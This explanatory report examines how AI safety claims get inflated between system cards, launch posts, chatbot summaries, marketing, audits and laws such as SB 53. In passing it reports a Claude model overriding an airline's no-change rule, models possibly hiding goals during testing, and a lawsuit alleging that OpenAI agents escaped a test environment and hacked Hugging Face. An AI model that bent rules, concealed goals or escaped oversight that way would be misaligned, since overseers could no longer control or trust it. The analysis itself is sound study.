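The trial couldn't rule out a wrong dose in one of every 25 answers, and it included no children. Yet each writer could defend their version as a fair shortening of the previous one. Researchers have measured changes like these, though mostly in medicine and science rather than AI.

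### University press releases and the news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the research papers they described and with 668 news stories. The researchers looked for advice more direct than the paper's, stronger causal claims drawn from correlations, and conclusions about humans drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, on which "wine might increase cancer risk" ranks below "wine increases cancer risk".

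| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the news stories with exaggerated advice followed a press release that already contained it, although journalists often get the blame for hype. Sumner and colleagues hold scientists largely responsible, because scientists approve most of these releases. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because something in the original paper might have led both press officers and journalists to exaggerate.

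Exaggeration also didn't clearly win more coverage. Newspapers covered 59% of the releases with exaggerated advice and 52% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the data don't rule out a real advantage of about 20 percentage points for exaggeration. Releases with a caveat about a causal claim got coverage more often than those without one (69% against 51%), but caveats were rare and this difference could also be due to chance. The study therefore provides no support for cutting caveats to win coverage. Universities may have responded to the research. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports an improvement after it.

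An AI developer usually writes both the system card and the announcement, so it has at least as good a chance as a university of keeping the two consistent. But the study's percentages can't be applied to AI. The study used the published paper as its baseline, whether or not the paper was right. A system card doesn't normally go through a journal's peer review and may already overstate its results, which a similar study of launch posts would miss.

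### Summaries written by language models

Readers can also paste a long report into a chatbot and ask for the main points. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles, and collected 4,900 summaries. It counted a conclusion as broad if it applied to a whole category without saying how many of its members, used the present tense, or recommended an action.

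One of the papers found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 model summarised the drug as "effective and safe" for young people with the disease. The summary left out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim of safety that the quoted conclusion doesn't make.

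Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When the models were asked only to summarise them, the number rose to 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with LLaMA 3.3. Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies mostly raised the number further, to 87 with DeepSeek and 80 with ChatGPT-4o, although it fell to 24 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, just as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but they didn't test this explanation. A lower temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was associated with fewer broad conclusions.

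The study's own figures are easy to overstate. It describes LLaMA 3.3's tendency to generalise as 39 times that of the abstracts, but this is a ratio of odds. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so 20 out of 100 gives odds of 1 to 4, and 89 out of 100 gives about 8 to 1. The odds rose more than thirtyfold, but the number of summaries with a broad conclusion rose only about four and a half times, so a headline saying "39 times more likely" would be wrong.

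The paper also says that the tendency "was not observed" in Claude's summaries. But the count for Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled from 20 to 40, an increase that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for other factors. This leaves open whether Claude has the same tendency, so their advice to use Claude for summaries has weaker support than it seems to.

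People can do better than most of these models did. Experts' summaries of the same 100 medical articles, written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*, did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. The comparison did not include press officers or marketing staff, who have more reason to exaggerate.

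Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, and none of the texts was a system card, so nobody should quote these rates for AI safety reports. The researchers also judged only the wording of claims, and neither the present tense nor cautious phrasing shows whether a claim is true or well supported. The warning still applies that asking a chatbot for accuracy may not produce it. Anyone who plans to rely on a claim in a chatbot's summary of a safety report should find the sentence in the report that it came from.

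### Medical devices and the word "AI"

Marketing departments write the last version of a claim. In *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) compared the marketing of 119 medical devices that the FDA cleared between November 2021 and March 2022 with the public summaries of their 510(k) clearances. A 510(k) clearance rests on a device's similarity to an older one.

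For 15 of the 119 devices (12.6%), the marketing claimed AI or used similar language, but the clearance summary didn't mention AI and the product wasn't on the FDA's list of AI devices. For another eight, the marketing only hinted at AI, with words such as "smart". The other 96 were consistent, but 52 of those mentioned AI in neither the marketing nor the clearance summary. Of the 67 devices whose marketing claimed or suggested AI, 22% had a clear mismatch.

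Clark and colleagues checked whether one word appeared in two documents. That can't show that any of these devices was unsafe, and they say they didn't mean to suggest it. Even a mismatch was sometimes hard to judge. They counted NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system, as one, although its clearance summary mentions an algorithm.

Their own summary slightly overstates what their method can show. It describes some devices as "not approved by the FDA for use of AI or ML", but the evidence is only that the public documents don't mention AI. Those documents leave out a great deal. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices and found that the documents gave a sample size for only 46.7% of them and an assessment of bias for 8.7%. The FDA's reviewers may have had information that the public documents omit. A comparison of AI launch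 posts with system cards would have the same problem, since a developer may hold evidence that it didn't put in the card.

### System cards and their announcements

No study on this scale seems to have compared system cards with their launch posts. The available evidence is mostly individual examples, usually picked because they looked bad.

Chan's July 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives several examples. In one, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, when it reasoned step by step. OpenAI had tested the rival models in its comparison without step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested the same way. The caption gave the method for GPT-4o but didn't make clear that the other models hadn't reasoned step by step.

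His other example is a safety study in which OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five parts of planning a biological weapon. According to Chan, experts did better on all five parts with the model, and students on three. OpenAI treated the parts as separate experiments, required stronger evidence for each, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the parts belong to one task and that together they do show a significant effect for experts. There is a reason for the stricter standard, since running five tests makes a false positive more likely. But "no statistically significant effect" means only that the study failed to establish one, so a journalist who shortened it to "GPT-4 doesn't help" would make an uncertain result sound reassuring.

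Companies sometimes reinterpret a test result in a launch post. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5, a customer wanted to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's rules forbade. The expected answer was a refusal, but the model upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. In its launch post, as quoted by dave.engineer, Anthropic called this "insightful (and legitimate)", though it disclosed that the expected answer was a refusal. An airline that meant the rule strictly might still consider refusal the right answer.

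Anthropic's launch material for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, called it the company's most aligned model to date, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5*. The evidence was an automated audit in which Opus 5 scored 2.3 for misaligned behaviour, the lowest of Anthropic's recent models. The launch material restates this result fairly faithfully, because it names the test and gives the score. Its one overstatement is "to date", which extends the comparison from recent models to all earlier ones.

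The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the company had judged an existing model, Claude Fable 5, to pose "very low alignment risk". It says Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed "no new concerning alignment properties". In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card's further qualification that the risk, although very low, is higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview.

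So a model can be Anthropic's most aligned and still be riskier than some of its older ones. Anthropic had made both points in its April card for Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of that card, quotes it as calling the model the "best-aligned" so far by a significant margin, and also the one that likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk. This can happen because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does four times as much harm each time, the expected harm doubles.

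"Most aligned" is therefore an accurate report of the audit score, and the card's own summary doesn't overstate the risk finding. But someone who sees only the launch wording may take it to mean "safest". A clause saying that the risk was higher than for older models would have prevented this.

Anthropic also said at the launch that the filters that block requests for help with hacking would trigger 85% less often, thezvi reports. It had also decided to let people use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is often legitimate security work. Readers can't tell from the 85% figure alone whether the filters became better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones or simply block fewer kinds of request.

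A faithful summary also repeats any flaws in the card it summarises. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique from June 2026, praises the card for that earlier model as thorough and honest about its limits, but finds some of its verdicts more confident than the methods warrant. One reason it gives is that the evaluators were largely models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A card can also misstate test conditions. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" (a token is a short piece of text). Anyone who had copied the first version would have understated how much computation the test allowed.

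### What US law asks of advertisers

In the United States, a company needs evidence for its advertising claims when it makes them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, calls this evidence substantiation. An unsubstantiated claim can break the law even if nobody has shown it to be false, and the company can't fix this by running tests afterwards.

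The FTC applied this rule to IntelliVision, a company that sold facial recognition software for products such as home security systems. FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* sets out the company's claims and what the agency says lay behind them:

| IntelliVision's claim | The evidence, according to the FTC |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Outside the best 100 in tests by NIST, the US standards agency, of how often software fails to match two images of the same person |
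| "Zero gender or racial bias" | In NIST's tests, error rates differed by sex and region of birth |
| Training on "millions of faces" | Images of about 100,000 people, plus altered versions of them |
| A photo or video "cannot" fool the system | Some testing, but not enough for an unqualified claim |

IntelliVision settled, so these remain allegations. If they are true, lack of testing was only part of the problem, because the company had submitted its software to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the public results contradicted its advertising. Altered images may be useful for training, but they don't increase the number of people in the data, so the "millions of faces" resemble the 300 test requests that were 30 requests, each worded ten ways.

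"Bias" was another undefined term. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, supported the complaint but declined to rule that unbiased software must have equal error rates for every group. He argued in a statement printed with the agency's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) that if the company had a particular meaning in mind, it should have said so. Since it didn't, in his view it had to support every meaning a reasonable customer might take from the words, including equal error rates.

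A seller that uses a vague term therefore needs evidence for each reasonable reading of it. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertised a chatbot as "safe" would need evidence for each reasonable reading of that word, or would need to use a narrower one. It is less clear how far the rule applies to a system card, which is a technical report but also helps to sell the model.

The order prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance across demographic groups or its ability to detect a faked face. For 20 years, with some exceptions, the company may claim accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias only if it already has competent and reliable testing to support the claim. Qualified people must do the testing objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must also record the dates, methods and results, how many images were used,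 how many different people appeared in them, any changes made to the images, and anything that "calls into question or contradicts the results". With those records, an outsider could check most of the conditions that sales pages leave out.

The FTC announced that it had approved the final order 5–0 after receiving no public comments. Each later violation could cost the company up to $51,744, according to the FTC's December 2024 figure.

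### Enforcement since the IntelliVision order

The FTC's approach to AI changed under the Trump administration. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December, the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write customer reviews. In its original complaint, the FTC had objected that people might use the tool to produce fake reviews.

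That case was about a product's capabilities, whereas IntelliVision's was about the company's claims for its product. *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, calls the result a "dual approach" of less enforcement over AI's actual capabilities but continued enforcement over false statements about them. The IntelliVision order appears to remain in force.

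Later cases fit this description. In 2025 the FTC began more than a dozen cases over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities, many of them about claims made to other businesses, according to Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026). In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement on a different kind of deception, in which a company secretly steers its AI's answers away from accuracy. The statement would not be binding and doesn't treat ordinary AI errors as deception in themselves, according to Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026).

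Enforcement can be slow even when the evidence is public. IntelliVision began making its claims in late 2018, and the FTC announced its complaint in December 2024. For much of that time, a manufacturer thinking of buying the software could have compared the sales page with NIST's website.

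## Compliance reports and certificates read as proof of safety

A buyer who distrusts a sales page can ask for a document signed by an independent auditor. AI companies often offer a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Both take real work to get, but the auditor looks mainly at how the company runs itself and doesn't decide whether its model is safe.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

An accountant writes a SOC 2 report under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report is about a company's controls, which are the routine steps it takes to manage risks, such as cancelling a departing employee's passwords. Nearly every report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

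In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

Suppose the developer of the imagined assistant has a rule that it cancels people's access within a day of their leaving. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the auditor considers whether the developer's procedure would achieve this if staff followed it. For a Type 2 report on January to June, the auditor might pick 25 of the people who left and check their records. If the developer cancelled access late for two of them, the auditor would list both cases and judge whether they were serious enough to affect the opinion. These checks matter because somebody with an old password might steal customers' conversations, but the auditor could do all of them without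 sending the assistant a message.

A developer can also make a safety test one of its controls, for example by requiring the safety team to test the assistant on the 300 harmful requests before each release and a manager to approve the results. The auditor can then look for the test log and the manager's signature. If the assistant gave 40 harmful answers and the manager approved the results anyway, the control still worked as written.

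"Processing integrity" is probably the easiest of these terms to misread. To an accountant, it means roughly that a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. A payroll system has it if everyone gets the right pay. A buyer may take it to mean that a chatbot's answers are true, though the auditor may never have considered whether they are.

The full SOC 2 report identifies the system, the period and subjects covered, and any exceptions, but companies usually show it only to customers and others with a business reason to read it. The public sees "SOC 2 compliant" on a website, without the type of report.

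### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system". The term refers to the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its work on AI, rather than to software. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register, describes the standard as requirements for setting up, maintaining and continually improving such a system.

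In its January announcement, Anthropic (2025) called its certificate "certification for responsible AI" in the headline and, more exactly, certification "for our AI management system" in the first sentence. The company described the certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate risks. That is a claim about the framework, and a company with an excellent procedure for finding risks may still find large ones.

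The date also limits what the certificate could show about any particular model. Anthropic announced it on 13 January 2025, four months before releasing Claude Opus 4, so the auditor can't have relied on tests of the finished Opus 4 or any later model. Salesforce's page about its own certificates, *ISO 42001:2023*, gives their term as three years, with yearly audits in between. On that schedule, Anthropic's would last until about January 2028. The yearly audits can check that Anthropic still follows its procedures as it releases new models, but a procedure can stay the same while the models become much more dangerous.

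The standard also leaves each organisation to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. One developer might accept a harmful answer to one request in a hundred and another to one in a million, yet both could document their limits, test against them and earn a certificate.

ServiceNow, which sells software for office work, calls its certification a milestone in making AI "safer, more transparent, and more reliable". A footnote says the certificate's scope is "limited to the Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) supporting ServiceNow AI", including agents and tools that use models from other companies. A reader who skips the footnote could easily think that an auditor had measured those improvements. An auditor can examine how ServiceNow chose and manages another company's model, but the certificate wouldn't cover how that company trained it.

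The documents compare as follows:

| Document | What the auditor assesses | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 1 | the design of controls for a named system | one date |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | the design of the controls and how they worked | a stated period |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | an AI management system within a stated scope | three years, with yearly audits |

The documents still have some value, because a company that assigns responsibility for risks and keeps records is presumably more likely to notice a bad test result than one that doesn't. But Anaplan, a business software company, overstates that value when it describes the standard as certifying an audited system that "actually proves" a vendor's commitments to transparency and accountability. The same page correctly explains that the auditor evaluates an organisation's processes. Such an audit can support the claim that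 a company follows its processes, at least in the cases the auditor looked at, but this falls well short of proof.

### The expectation gap

Financial auditors have had this problem for decades. A clean audit opinion means that a company's accounts present its finances fairly in all important respects. Some shareholders take it as a sign that the company is a good investment, although accurate accounts can show a company losing money every year. Researchers use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what auditors can verify and what readers expect of them. The term goes back at least to a 1974 article by Carl Liggio, which Seth and Sankarapu cite.

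A 1993 study they also cite, by the accounting researcher Brenda Porter, helps to separate the causes. Readers may expect something that no auditor could reasonably provide, or something reasonable that the auditing standards don't require. Or the standards may require what readers expect, but the auditor failed to do it.

Each cause has a different remedy. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot because its maker has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the chatbot then gives a patient a dangerous dose. If the hospital thought the certificate ruled out every mistake, it expected too much, and a clearer explanation would have helped. If it expected someone to have checked the chatbot's doses against a pharmacist's, that was reasonable, but the hospital needed a different kind of assessment. If the certificate's scope included a procedure for such checks, but the auditor never looked at whether anyone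 followed it, a clearer explanation would not have helped. The Nimrod's independent adviser failed in this last way when it signed off hazard reports without reading them.

### Fragile assurance

In their May 2026 position paper, Seth and Sankarapu argue that AI laws have a related gap, because the evidence these laws accept presumes more access to a model than independent testers can get. They call this the "audit gap".

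They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim can still be true.

Both conditions can apply to the imagined assistant. "Version 3 gave no harmful answer to the 300 requests" is fragile if outsiders can't get version 3 or the grader's rule. If the developer publishes both, that claim is no longer fragile, but "the assistant is safe" still is, because repeating a test of 300 requests doesn't establish safety. Guarantee inflation requires a change, whereas a claim can be fragile from the day someone first makes it.

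### The access that laws presume

Seth and Sankarapu coded 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, including one bill that never became law and the voluntary frameworks of AI developers. They used Casper and colleagues' scale of access to a model. At the lowest level, a tester can only send the model messages and read the answers. The next level adds documents about the model. Above that, the tester sees some of the model's internal activity, and at the level after that, all its weights and training data. At the highest level, a state uses its legal authority to look inside.

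For each instrument, they asked what access its accepted evidence assumes and what access testers such as METR and Apollo Research routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They rated the instrument green if testers had enough access, amber if a special arrangement could close the gap, and red if testers would need access that nobody yet provides at scale. Sixteen came out amber and three red. Singapore's AI Verify was partly green, and a United Nations resolution got no rating. These are the ratings most relevant here:

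| Instrument | Access presumed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | documents, and partly the model's internals | red |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | behaviour and documents | amber |
| California's SB 53 | behaviour and documents | red |
| Singapore's AI Verify | behaviour | green for narrow claims, amber for the rest |

The first row is rated red partly because the EU Act requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but sets no standard for how accurate an interpretation must be. Seth and Sankarapu think a provider could satisfy a permissive reading of this rule by supplying a picture that highlights the words that seemed to influence an answer. Such a picture may not show how the model reached that answer.

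AI Verify did better because it mostly requires things that behavioural tests can measure, such as bias on stated metrics or robustness to specified inputs. It doesn't require those tests to show that a model has no hidden goal, which they can't do if the model hides the goal during testing.

The red rating for SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, is harder to defend. The law presumes the same access as the EU rules rated amber. The paper explains that tests and documents can't verify "the catastrophic-risk claims the statute requires", such as the absence of hidden objectives. So the rating reflects a shortage of suitable evidence more than of access, and the same reasoning would seem to make the EU's rules for general-purpose models red too.

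The statute doesn't clearly require those claims either. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and of their results. A developer could comply by reporting that it had looked for hidden goals and couldn't rule them out. Readers who take the report's existence as proof that the model has no such goals create an expectation gap of their own. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that many of these laws deliberately require a documented process because complete verification is impossible, so the gap may be partly intended.

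They also acknowledge how much judgement the coding involved. Identifying the access a law presumes is mostly descriptive, but deciding what access testers ought to have is partly normative. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal texts and used secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. SB 53 was one of the four, yet the paper wrongly says the law has no civil penalties. The text also gives the number of red rows as four, but the table has three, apparently because the text counts the vetoed bill SB 1047 twice. These slips don't undo the main finding, but they are a reason to check a row before relying on it.

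To test the finding, Seth and Sankarapu reconsidered the five amber ratings most open to dispute. They report that even if all five turned green for narrow claims, 17 of the 21 instruments would still have a gap for at least one kind of claim. This weakens the charge that a few generous or harsh ratings decided the result, but not broader objections to the method, such as the one about SB 53.

### Why the gap might persist

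Seth and Sankarapu think three pressures favour weak evidence. Companies want to release models quickly, governments want their own industries to compete, and behavioural tests are easier to run than studies of a model's internals. They call the combined effect an "incentive gradient". Once a law accepts a quick test as sufficient, the people drafting the next law are likely to accept the same test, and developers have even less reason to pay for stronger evidence.

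Seth and Sankarapu's main example is California. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required third-party checks and a way to shut models down. SB 53, which replaced it, still addresses catastrophic risk but relies on disclosure. They also point out that Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and that the name of the international summits changed from "Safety" in 2023 to "Impact" in 2026. Names are weak evidence of what an institute does, and they also report that outside testing of models grew over the same period. They treat the cycle as a reason to expect the gap to last, but don't claim to have proved that it causes the gap or that the gap is growing at any particular rate.

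They propose that lawmakers state what behavioural tests can establish, and treat narrow claims separately from claims that a hidden property is absent. In a voluntary pilot, developers would also let an independent tester reproduce evidence from inside the model, in a secure computing environment. For example, a classifier reading the model's internal activity would have to score at least 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The tester or an independent verification body would set that minimum in advance, and the developer's contract with the tester could raise it but not lower it. The tester would publish the result even if the evidence fell short of the minimum.

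Seth and Sankarapu consider parts of this feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full procedure remains an aspiration for models above 405 billion. They raise the strongest objection themselves: a classifier's score could become another certificate that people read too much into. They would require three kinds of internal evidence to agree, and if the pilot failed, they would have governments ask developers for narrower claims.

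### SB 53's rule on misleading statements

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer largely writes its own rules. The law also bans certain "materially false or misleading" statements. In law, that usually means wrong enough to matter to someone's decision. No frontier developer may make such a statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not make one about whether it has implemented, or complies with, its own framework.

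The ban doesn't apply to a statement made "in good faith" that "was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so sincerity isn't enough. Suppose a developer tests its model with single, simple questions, then announces that the model "cannot help anyone build a biological weapon". The people who wrote the announcement may have believed it, but if the company's own testers had warned that longer conversations might get more help from the model, the company would struggle to defend the statement as reasonable.

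This is more forgiving than the rule for advertising, which requires a company to have evidence before it makes a claim. Under SB 53, the Attorney General would have to show that a statement was false or misleading, and a statement with weak support isn't always false or misleading. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the good-faith exception among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

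The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies that maximum to each violation and lets only the Attorney General sue for it. Its penalties cover only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the section sets no penalty for making them.

The good-faith exception covers statements, but these sections have no such exception for failing to follow the framework, which is a separate violation. A large developer that honestly misread its own framework might therefore avoid a penalty for falsely stating that it complied, but still face one for the failure itself.

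The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no mechanism to verify that companies keep their commitments. It adds that a company has no duty to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. The second point needs qualifying, because a large developer must describe its mitigations in its framework and comply with what it wrote. But the developer writes the framework, so it decides how much to promise.

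Employees can partly make up for the lack of inspection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees who believe a large developer has made materially false or misleading statements about its framework, or isn't following it, can now report the developer to the authorities. In what it publishes, a developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must generally describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

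New York's RAISE Act may give investigators another way to find inflated claims. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that developers must publish a framework and a report on each model, and send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. The law expressly forbids materially false or misleading statements in the confidential material. If a developer gave the state a cautious account and the public a confident one, investigators could compare the two.

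### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

SB 53 had been in effect for about a month when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

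OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with the model. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that internal experts had confirmed this.

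The dispute is partly about what the framework required. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. When a developer explains its rule in the same report where it says a model has passed, readers may suspect that it chose the explanation to fit the model. OpenAI may still have meant the rule that way all along, and its published reply doesn't settle the question.

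The rest of the dispute is about evidence, and would remain even if everyone accepted OpenAI's reading. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and used tests it believed could stand in for one. "Did not demonstrate" fairly describes the result of such tests. But to justify leaving out the safeguards, OpenAI needed the stronger claim that the model lacked the ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove this, since an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason for doubt, but a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of whatever level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind.

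In September the Midas Project alleged further violations. OpenAI had published a second document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, and promised in it to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulations.

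OpenAI had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, so readers did get a warning about hacking. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess "loss of control". If that is right, results under it can't replace the loss-of-control result promised under the other framework. OpenAI might have assessed loss of control privately, but the statute requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it conducts under its framework.

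The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on either complaint, so the claim that OpenAI broke SB 53 remains an allegation.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said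 that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The disputed assurance was about OpenAI's procedures, which an auditor can check more easily than a model's hidden goals. But an auditor who confirmed only that OpenAI had a monitoring procedure would not have learned whether anyone was acting on its warnings.

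## Stating a claim's limits and testing them in review

If developers published the limits of a safety claim together with the claim, buyers would depend less on certificates and auditors would know exactly which statement to check.

### A bounded version of the claim

"The assistant is safe" goes far beyond the 300-request test, but the developer can write a claim that the test does support. Suppose the public list contains 5,000 requests, and the developer drew its 300 at random and chose a limit of 1% before testing. The first six rows of the table are the fields of an ordinary claim, and the last three state its limits more fully.

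| Field | Bounded claim |
|---|---|
| System and version | version 3, ordinary settings |
| Property | harmful answers, by the grader's published rule |
| Acceptable limit | fewer than 1 request in 100 |
| Conditions of use | requests from the named list, sent as single messages in English |
| Period | from the March test to the end of September, if version 3 and its settings stay the same |
| Confidence | 95%, if the assumptions hold |
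| Assumptions | the grader recognises harmful answers; version 3 treats a listed request the same way in a test as in real use |
| Exclusions | requests not on the list, conversations, other languages, deliberate attacks, other kinds of harm |
| Refuting result | seven or more harmful answers to 300 new random requests from the list |

An assumption is something the claim depends on but the test did not establish, so the claim loses its support if the assumption is false. An exclusion is a use the claim doesn't cover. However badly the assistant behaves in that use, the claim can still be true. A developer can make almost any claim true by excluding enough, so customers should compare the exclusions with how they plan to use the assistant. If most of them hold long conversations with it, this claim is accurate but not much use to them.

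The developer would need another assumption to cover similar requests that aren't on the list. The list is public, so version 3 may have learned during training to refuse the exact wordings on it.

Nine rows are too many for a sales page, so the developer could approve a short version in advance, such as "In a March test, version 3 gave no harmful answers to 300 single-message requests in English." This version leaves out a lot, but it is true and short enough for a marketing department to use unchanged.

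### Four statuses for a claim

Srivastava's R-BED procedure requires developers to set the limit before the test, and it gives each claim one of four statuses. A claim is "supported (bounded)" if adequate evidence supports it for the stated versions, conditions and period. It is "refuted" if acceptable evidence shows a violation, and "unresolved" if something crucial is missing, such as enough trials or a reliable grader. "Not applicable" needs a written reason that a reviewer can check. For example, a claim about images doesn't apply if version 3 accepts only text.

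With a limit of 1%, the possible results of the 300-request test can be sorted like this:

| Harmful answers among 300 | Status of "below 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | supported within its bounds |
| 1 to 6 | unresolved |
| 7 or more | refuted |

One harmful answer raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, so the test no longer supports the claim. It doesn't refute the claim either, because a model with a true rate of 0.5% would usually give at least one harmful answer in 300. If the true rate were 1%, only about 3% of tests would produce seven or more harmful answers, and fewer would if the rate were lower. Seven is therefore the cut-off for refuting the claim at the same 5% standard used for the upper bound.

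A model that meets the limit can easily end up "unresolved" under these rules. If its true rate of harmful answers is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 requests without one. A developer that expects a few failures should plan a larger test. A test with 2,000 requests could allow up to 12 harmful answers and still support the 1% limit, and the same model would pass about four times in five. The developer has to set the number of requests and the number of harmful answers allowed before the test starts, or it could keep adding requests until the result looked good.

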